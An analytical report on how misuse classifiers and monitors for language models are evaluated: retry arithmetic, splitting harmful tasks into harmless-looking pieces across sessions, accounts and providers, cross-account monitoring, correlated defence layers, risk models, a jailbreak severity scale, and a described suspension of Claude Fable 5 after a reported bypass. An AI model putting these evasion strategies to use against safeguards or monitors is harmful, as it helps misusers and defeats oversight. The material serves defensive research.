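Suppose a task has eight harmful steps and the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. An attacker who is blocked on the fifth step still has the answers to the first four, and needs to retry only that step. This takes 10 attempts per step on average, or 80 for the whole task. In general, n steps with a miss rate of q take n/q attempts on average, so an eight-step task takes eight times as many attempts as a one-step task. The chance that all eight steps get through on the first try is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million, but this isn't the attacker's chance of success because the attacker can retry.

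If the steps have different miss rates, the average number of attempts is the sum of 1/q over the steps, where q is each step's miss rate, so the step with the lowest miss rate adds the most attempts. For example, if seven steps have a miss rate of 50% and an eighth has a miss rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,014 attempts on average, 1,000 of them for the eighth step, even though the average miss rate is 44%. A developer can therefore protect a whole task by blocking one indispensable step very reliably, provided that the attacker can't get that step done elsewhere.

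Chained tasks also trigger many blocks, an average of 72 in the 80 attempts. If each block has a 10% chance of ending the account, an attacker has only a 0.6% chance of finishing all eight steps on one account. But the attacker can carry the answers over to a new account after each ban, and then needs about eight accounts on average. A developer who could link those accounts would see 72 blocks from one attacker, instead of about nine on each account.

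### Divided tasks

If an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each harmless on their own, a classifier that checks one request at a time can label every request correctly and the attacker can still complete the task. The miss rate is then undefined, because it is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and there are no harmful requests.

If a tester labelled every request in a harmful task as harmful because of its purpose, the measured miss rate would be misleading. A network administrator and an intruder might both ask how to list the machines on a network. A classifier that sees only the text gives both questions the same score, so it can't block the intruder without blocking the administrator. It misses such requests because the text doesn't show who is asking or why, and neither retraining nor a lower threshold would supply that information.

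Attackers already spread harmful tasks over many requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers targeted thirty organisations and gave Claude small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

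The measure that fits a divided task is task-level success: whether the attacker completes the whole harmful task within a stated budget of requests, accounts and time. A tester judges the finished product, so it doesn't matter how many requests the attacker used or whether any of them looked harmful. The tester also has to state which other tools the attacker had, because some attackers would have succeeded without the model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, subtract that baseline to get the uplift:

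uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate with a weaker, unguarded model alone.

If attackers complete 35% of tasks with the guarded model and 30% without it (invented figures), the model raises their success rate by 5 percentage points, whatever its classifier's miss rate is.

### How much dividing a task helps

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave an early demonstration in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a capable, well-guarded model with a weaker model that refused less often, and gave the pair 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while neither succeeded on more than about 3% alone. Nobody bypassed a safeguard, because the stronger model did only harmless work. GPT-4 graded the programs, which is a weakness, but grading errors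 are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The 2025 benchmark tested harder material. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate biology questions and kept 50. Strong models that would answer them agreed on the answers, safety-trained models refused them, and weak models usually got them wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. The uplift is well below 50 points, however, because the questions were multiple choice and the weak model scored near chance by itself. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, jailbreaks did better than dividing the questions (88.7% against 82.0%). Dividing a task therefore seems to help most against the models that refuse most.

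GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so many of them evidently didn't look harmless. Real divided tasks probably fall between the two pure cases, so a classifier could fairly block only some of their steps.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two tasks, one involving phishing and one an incendiary weapon. Across 1,080 runs, they kept the pieces of each task the same and changed only how they delivered them. A run succeeded if it earned at least half the points on a list of components. The success rate was 18.7% when all the pieces came in one request, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. The models also refused less often when the pieces were more separated. Separating the pieces made little difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

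The scoring is somewhat lenient. Two of the eight points in the phishing task reward the absence of something, so a run that produced nothing could earn them. GPT-5.6 Sol got each of these points in 21.7% of its phishing runs without producing either of the two things the task required. Two points aren't enough for a run to count as a success, but they make it easier for a partly completed run to qualify.

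The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues spread tasks over separate accounts. A weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught almost every attack divided within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread over accounts.

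### Reading more than one request

The obvious remedy is to score many requests together. This can work even if each request reveals little about the user's purpose. In the 2025 benchmark, an off-the-shelf classifier, Llama Guard 3, had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.60 on the pieces of divided tasks, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Suppose the scores for malicious and benign users follow bell curves of equal width, and the small difference between their averages produces the area of 0.60. Adding the scores of n independent requests makes that difference n times as large but the random spread only √n times as large. With 30 requests per user, the area would rise to about 0.92.

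That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all of the attacker's requests belong to the harmful task. If the 30 requests are mixed with 270 unrelated ones, the area drops to about 0.67. Requests from one person also aren't independent. A virologist's harmless questions may all score a little high for the same reason, so adding up their scores would make an innocent specialist look more suspicious with each one.

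To limit the dilution, Brown and colleagues kept only each user's 30 or so highest-scoring requests and ran a second classifier on them together. With Llama-3-70B as the second classifier, the area rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier they had trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of harmless filler still raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried.

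Isak and Dressman instead record which components of an attack each user has obtained. For each session, a language model checks the answers against an expert-written list of the components that various attacks need. The system combines the results from all of a user's sessions and flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to the record. On 336 test histories, this system caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately.

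The two systems ran at different operating points, however. If half the histories were attacks, the published figures imply false-positive rates of about 1.8% for the session-by-session detector and 3.6% for the accumulated record, so some of the gain may come from a looser threshold. The accumulated record did detect more attacks and raise fewer false alarms than a third system, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages. But the accumulated record can recognise only attacks whose components an expert has listed. Components also never leave the record, so a long-standing user with varied interests could eventually collect enough of them by accident to be flagged.

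### Linking accounts

Keeping a record for each user is little help if the attacker has many accounts. Brown and colleagues built a monitor in 2026 that looks for similar content across accounts. It scores each request as usual, groups it with similar requests from other users, and passes a group to a language model only when the group has accumulated enough suspicious material. The monitor therefore adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

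The researchers mixed attacks with up to 100 times as many harmless conversations. At the 100-to-1 ratio, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best conventional monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. At another setting, the new monitor caught 85% with false alarms in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the conventional one caught as many only with false alarms in 9%. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it, so some attackers may have got much of what they wanted before being blocked.

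The improvement is modest, and the test was fairly easy in that one conversation in a hundred was an attack, far more than a developer would expect for serious misuse. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Six people with full knowledge of the monitor also spent two months attacking it. They found ways to make related requests fall into different groups, which led the team to change the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same jailbreak when they switch accounts. Comparing accounts may therefore help against retries as well as divided tasks.

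### When the alarm goes off

An alarm about a sequence of requests also has to come at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) marked the stretch of each harmful transcript from the AI agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the task. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the divided tasks. But the first alarm fell within the marked stretch in only 14% to 50% of them, mostly because it came too early.

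An early flag still stops the attack, so it may not be a security failure, but it is difficult to justify. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful. A developer who banned the user at that moment would have little evidence to show in an appeal.

A monitor that saw the whole conversation caught 96% of the divided tasks, but one that saw only the agent's latest message still caught 78%. The agent's own actions often revealed the purpose, even when the user's requests didn't. A single model wrote all of these transcripts, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors, so the figures are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform against a determined attacker.

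The monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, but a developer who wants to find people who keep trying after a refusal might reasonably count them as correct.

### How errors build up

A monitor that keeps a record of alarms also records false ones. If the false-positive rate is 0.05% per exchange, the retry formula gives a harmless user a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 exchanges. The table uses the same rate and assumes that false alarms occur at random.

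| Harmless exchanges (illustration) | At least 1 alarm | At least 3 alarms | At least 5 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.002% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 88% | 56% |

Requiring five alarms protects someone with 1,000 exchanges very well, but not a company whose agents have 10,000. A sensible rule would compare the number of alarms with the amount of use, or count only recent alarms. Either rule would still catch an attacker running the eight-step chained task, who triggers 72 blocks in 80 attempts.

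Counting alarms doesn't work against a harmful task split entirely into requests that each look harmless, because they trigger no more alarms than a harmless user's requests do. To find such a task, the monitor has to keep the content of requests that raised no alarm, or at least a summary of it, which reduces users' privacy.

### Retention and privacy

A monitor can compare requests only if the developer still has them, so Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its most capable models, such as Fable 5, for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously didn't keep. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives mass retrying and espionage campaigns as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. Staff can read a conversation only if the system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and Anthropic records each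 access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

Choosing how long to keep conversations involves a tradeoff, as choosing a threshold does. Keeping them longer makes slow attacks easier to find but exposes more harmless conversations to leaks, subpoenas and curious employees. Once the text is deleted, the monitor can't connect an old request to a new one unless it has kept a summary. A list of components like Isak and Dressman's takes little space and could be kept longer than the text, but it would amount to a permanent record of what each user might be able to build.

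Banks, law firms and hospitals often can't let an outside company store or read their data. In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out a system in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. The system entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

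This arrangement suits a customer who is the victim of, for instance, a rogue employee or a thief using stolen credentials. It offers much less protection if the people who receive the flags are the attackers, so a developer has to be careful about which customers it admits.

Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to multiply than user names. But a university may share an internet address, and a family may share a card. The monitor that groups similar requests doesn't need to identify users, but it can refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers wrote. It would be difficult to explain such a refusal to the user without revealing the strangers' conversations. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as both an ethical and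 a technical question.

### Attackers who use several providers

An attacker can also divide a task among several companies' models, so that each company's monitor has a record of only part of it. In the experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, the weaker models were open, and an attacker can run open models on a private computer without leaving a record. Isak and Dressman kept each task within one family of models. They expect an attacker would do better than their results show by sending each piece to the model least likely to refuse it.

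Companies could pool their records, but that would give even more people access to more users' conversations. Sharing only the details of confirmed attackers would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't help detect a harmful task that no single company had recognised.

A developer who can't see the other pieces can still measure what its own model contributes, by testing whether attackers with every other available tool complete more tasks when they also have the model. The result can change even if the model and its classifier stay the same, because any new release, including a competitor's, could supply a piece that attackers had been missing. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such tests for as long as a model is in use.

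## How do error rates combine with other defences into an estimate of risk?

A miss rate describes a classifier, but developers and governments also need to know how much harm a model adds. That depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they can try, and what they could have done without it.

### From a miss rate to expected harm

One way to write the chain is

extra harm per year = N × k × (s₁ − s₀) × h × D.

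N is the number of attackers in a year, and k is the number of times each can attempt the whole task. The chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it is s₁ with the guarded model and s₀ without it, so s₁ − s₀ is the uplift. A completed task leads to harm with probability h, and D is the size of that harm.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 attackers can each make two attempts a year, s₁ is 3%, s₀ is 2% and h is 10%. The model then adds 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years. Of these figures, the classifier's miss rate affects only s₁, through retries, bans and the number of harmful steps. A classifier that cut s₁ to 2.5% would halve the harm the model adds. If a competitor released an unguarded model that raised s₀ to 3%, the guarded model would add no harm, although attackers would do as much harm as before.

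| Term | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, N | Past cases, threat intelligence | Serious attacks are rare, and a better tool may attract new people |
| Attempts each, k | Tests of bans and identity checks | Attackers' money and patience are unknown |
| Success with the guarded model, s₁ | Red-teaming on whole tasks | Testers differ from real attackers |
| Success without it, s₀ | Trials with other tools | Changes whenever a new tool appears |
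| Chance and size of harm, h and D | Case studies, expert judgement | Few comparable events |

Testers can measure s₁ and s₀, at least for parts of a task, but the other terms rest largely on judgement, and experts disagree about them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors in a ransomware scenario. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

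The uncertainty is even larger for biological weapons. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated expected deaths from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. With a specified amount of AI help with laboratory work and planning, and no added safeguards, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Cutting a miss rate to a tenth could prevent many of those deaths, but any estimate of how many would be extremely rough.

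Expert estimates can agree and still all be wrong in the same direction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. That fivefold rise is close to Righetti's sevenfold one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The median virologist predicted a result of 30% for people with only the internet and 40% for people who also had a language model. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, expected 8% and 16%. Their forecasts were much closer to the trial's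 results, but they too overestimated the models' effect.

### What each layer of defence does

Developers combine classifiers with other protections so that a system can stay safe even if some of them fail. This approach is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

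The defences around a language model affect different terms of the chain. Trained refusals and classifiers lower s₁ by blocking requests. Access limits reduce N, the number of people who can attempt an attack with the model's help. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals, while the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Monitoring after the event can find patterns that a classifier missed and lead to bans, which reduce k.

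Fast repair limits how long a jailbreak keeps working. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its classifiers. Fast repair depends on the developer agreeing that a finding is serious. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables for updates, and don't guarantee that they will act.

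### Two layers that each miss 10%

Suppose a model's trained refusals and its classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can stop a request alone. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same requests, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, two layers with miss rates q₁ and q₂ both miss a share of

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)),

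where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ, so even a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. The joint rate can also fall below 1% if each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

When both layers have to flag a request before the system blocks it, a harmful request gets through if either layer misses it. In Anthropic's two-stage design, an exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the larger classifier. If each stage of such a cascade independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the cascade would miss 19%. The developer therefore has to set the first stage's threshold low enough that it misses very little.

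If each layer can block a request on its own, adding layers also raises the overall false-positive rate. Two independent layers, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would together block almost 2% of harmless requests.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different layers of defence missed the same actions, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The layers were a set of text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

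Yang converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges count as 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge as 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Accuracy measured alone was also a poor guide to what a layer would add. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% by a stricter definition of a miss, but every additional action it caught was one that the judges already covered.

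These results don't prove that the rules and judges fail independently, since the pair had only seven joint misses. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, and the rules missed 53% of one unfamiliar set. Still, trained refusals and a language-model classifier probably resemble two judges more than a judge and a rule list. Identity checks and payment records use entirely different information, so their failures are less likely to coincide with the classifier's.

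### How to test whether layers fail together

The basic test is to send the same harmful inputs to every layer separately, even if an earlier layer would have blocked them, and count the joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that testers also need to run the inputs on the model with no safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and tested them on 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the prompts at their chosen thresholds, so their misses matched perfectly, which could be mistaken for a shared weakness.

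Some requests are also easier to get answered than others, which makes any two layers appear correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack on the undefended model several times, and the results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. When they attacked each safeguard separately, no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. The safeguards were far from independent, but most of their correlation seemed to come from the requests and the model.

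An attacker faces all the layers at once, so the most direct test is to attack the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with six of the safeguards, leaving out the strongest. When they attacked each safeguard separately, all six failed on the same 47.3% of the harmful requests. The attack on the complete system succeeded on 57.3%, only modestly below the 64.7% for the best single safeguard. Part of the difference between 47.3% and 57.3% is probably chance, because an attack that fails on a request in one run may succeed in the next. Separate measurements also understated false refusals, implying that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts when it actually refused 83%. These are weak safeguards on a weak model, but the method would work equally well on a commercial system.

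### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could combine red-teaming with the rest of the chain. Their paper is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

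Red-teamers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Their results, with time added for bans, give E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Experts then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version. If an attacker with the unguarded version makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days without changing what the attacker has achieved by the end:

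p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Finally, the developer averages the chance of success over how long attackers are willing to persist, and multiplies the result by the number of attempts and the damage per success. The developer then subtracts the same figure calculated for a world without the assistant to get the added risk.

In the invented example below, jailbreaking takes two extra days for every day of useful work. An attacker who gives up after 90 days therefore gets only 30 days' worth of help.

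| Attacker gives up after (illustration) | Attempts per year | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 0.6% | 3% | 1% |
| 90 days | 3 | 1.8% | 9% | 3% |
| 180 days | 2 | 3.6% | 18% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.156 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.624 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.104, so the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added risk. That fraction would stay the same with a thousand attempts a year, or with ten times the damage per success, as long as the mix of patient and impatient attackers didn't change. A developer can therefore estimate the fraction of added risk its safeguards remove much more accurately than the risk itself.

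The calculation rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant changes the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
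- Safeguards slow attackers down but don't change which requests they make, or in what order.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is doubtful if a capable assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried. Attackers can also change their requests to avoid the safeguards, for example by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. Attempts stop being independent once attackers share a jailbreak.

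Clymer and colleagues address part of the last problem by having red-teaming continue after release. The developer promises to bring a rising risk under control within a month, by withdrawing access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to do the work. This delay depends on example values and assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. They also concede that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or requests.

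### How severe is a miss?

The safety case at least grades how helpful each answer is. A plain miss rate counts a useless answer and a disastrous one alike. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
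- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad or easy it is.

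The computed level is a minimum, so assessors can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. A developer can't argue the level down once it has been computed, but the four scores behind it are still open to dispute, and the disputes that Gleave describes would probably shift to those scores.

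Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and a test that counted misses would record one miss each time.

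In an invented example, two classifiers each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and each level of severity is five times as serious as the one below. The first classifier misses 20 requests, all through CJS-1 jailbreaks. The second misses five, four through CJS-1 jailbreaks and one through a CJS-4 jailbreak. If a CJS-1 miss counts as one unit, the first classifier's misses add up to 20 and the second's to 129, so the second let through more than six times as much danger with a quarter of the miss rate.

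*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes slightly different axes for the US government. One is "depth", which separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working throughout an AI agent's long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, although it would matter a great deal to an attacker who needs help with a whole intrusion. CNAS also considers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, which directly affects N.

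### What an imperfect filter is worth

A filter that experts can beat can still stop impatient and unskilled attackers, who may well be the majority of those who would misuse a model. In the example with three groups of attackers, suppose that finding a jailbreak took a fixed 40 days, after which the assistant answered everything. Attackers who give up after 30 days would get no help, while those who persist for 180 days would get 140 days of help. The delay also gives the developer time to repair the weakness. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks take a great deal of effort to produce, though it expects people to find some.

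But if one attacker publishes a jailbreak, everyone else skips the 40 days, and the expected successes rise to 0.78 a year for as long as the jailbreak works. Publication also alerts the developer. A jailbreak that circulates privately reaches fewer attackers but may work for much longer, so Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

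Weaker models may also offer the same help without a jailbreak. After the report that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what the jailbroken model had done. Several found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. These results support Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, though the company was judging its own product. They also mean that blocking those requests provides very little protection while inconveniencing legitimate users.

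Comparing a model with its competitors can understate risk when several companies do it at once. If two models offer attackers the same help, each company can truthfully report zero uplift from its own model, because attackers could use the other. Yet attackers would lose that help if both companies blocked it.

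## What can an outsider conclude from the figures developers publish?

A developer can estimate how much risk its safeguards remove because it has the test results, the traffic and the thresholds. Customers, researchers and governments mostly have to rely on its announcements and system cards, and a few outside tests. In June 2026, a dispute over how to interpret one finding took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for almost three weeks.

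### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government placed both under export controls that barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users.

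The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not specify the national security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass.

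Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, every leading developer would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

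The order is defensible even if all of that is true. Fable 5 had the abilities of a model that Anthropic gave only to trusted partners, and three days after launch officials knew of a way past part of its safeguards. A demonstration that stops at minor vulnerabilities doesn't prove that the method can't go further. But the UK AI Security Institute's long run of universal jailbreaks suggests that almost every safeguard would fail if the only test were whether a bypass exists.

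Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the new safeguards and those running when the government suspended the model, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The dispute was probably mainly about how strong the safeguards needed to be.

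Soon after launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs came from a different model and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers, and that a review of recent usage found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can find only the successes that reviewers recognise, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's examination of Pliny's examples. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* complained instead that the filters were quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, though within Anthropic's rights.

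### What "over 99%" leaves out

Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, kept the restriction to that one technique, which a shorter headline could easily have dropped. Even with the restriction, the announcement leaves several things open:

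- **The false-positive rate.** Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. A classifier that blocked every coding request would also stop the technique in over 99% of cases.
- **The number of attempts.** Three hundred attempts without a miss would be just enough to support "over 99%" at 95% confidence. A million attempts with 5,000 misses would support it too, and would give a far more precise miss rate.
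- **The variety of attempts.** A thousand attempts on one piece of software test much less than ten attempts on each of a hundred.
- **Success after adaptation.** The figure describes the technique as reported. A blocked attacker would change it.

Even an attacker who changes nothing important can retry. But Anthropic says that in the rare cases where the classifier misses an attempt, the model's answer may be too vague to help the attacker.

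The announcement is better evidence of how quickly Anthropic can repair a known weakness. The company announced the new classifier 18 days after the directive, so the known bypass might have stayed open for about that much longer if the government had left the model online until the repair.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied heavily on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block as a buffer against jailbreaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearly harmful requests score above 0.8, ambiguous ones between 0.6 and 0.8, and harmless ones below 0.6. If Anthropic sets the blocking threshold at 0.3, harmless requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.6 fall in the margin.

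If an attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 0.4, a request that would have scored 0.5 gets through, but one that would have scored 0.9 still scores 0.5, and the system blocks it. A jailbreak that lowers scores by δ lets through every request that originally scored up to t + δ, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and no margin, the same 0.4 reduction would let through almost anything.

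Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or some of the ambiguous requests behind it. At the end of June, it judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

The buffer works this well only if a jailbreak lowers all scores by about the same amount. A real jailbreak might disguise one dangerous kind of request very well without affecting the others, and then a wider margin wouldn't help. Testing is needed to find out whether jailbreaks usually leave scores within the margin.

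The margin also makes both error rates harder to define. In June, Anthropic described the harmless requests blocked in the margin as false positives. In September, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude harmless requests in the margin because Anthropic blocks them on purpose. For example, if a classifier blocked 1,000 harmless requests, 800 of them in the margin, the count of false positives would be 1,000 under the June description but could be 200 under the September definition.

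What counts as a miss depends on the same boundary. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained would therefore probably no longer count as a miss. Less than three months before the release, similar behaviour had been a reason to suspend a model.

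Published figures give only a rough idea of how much the margin hinders users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that rate includes correct blocks. It is also an average over all users, so a programmer or a biologist may have triggered the safeguards far more often.

A comparison of two models with different safeguards can be more informative. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so apart from chance, any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line.

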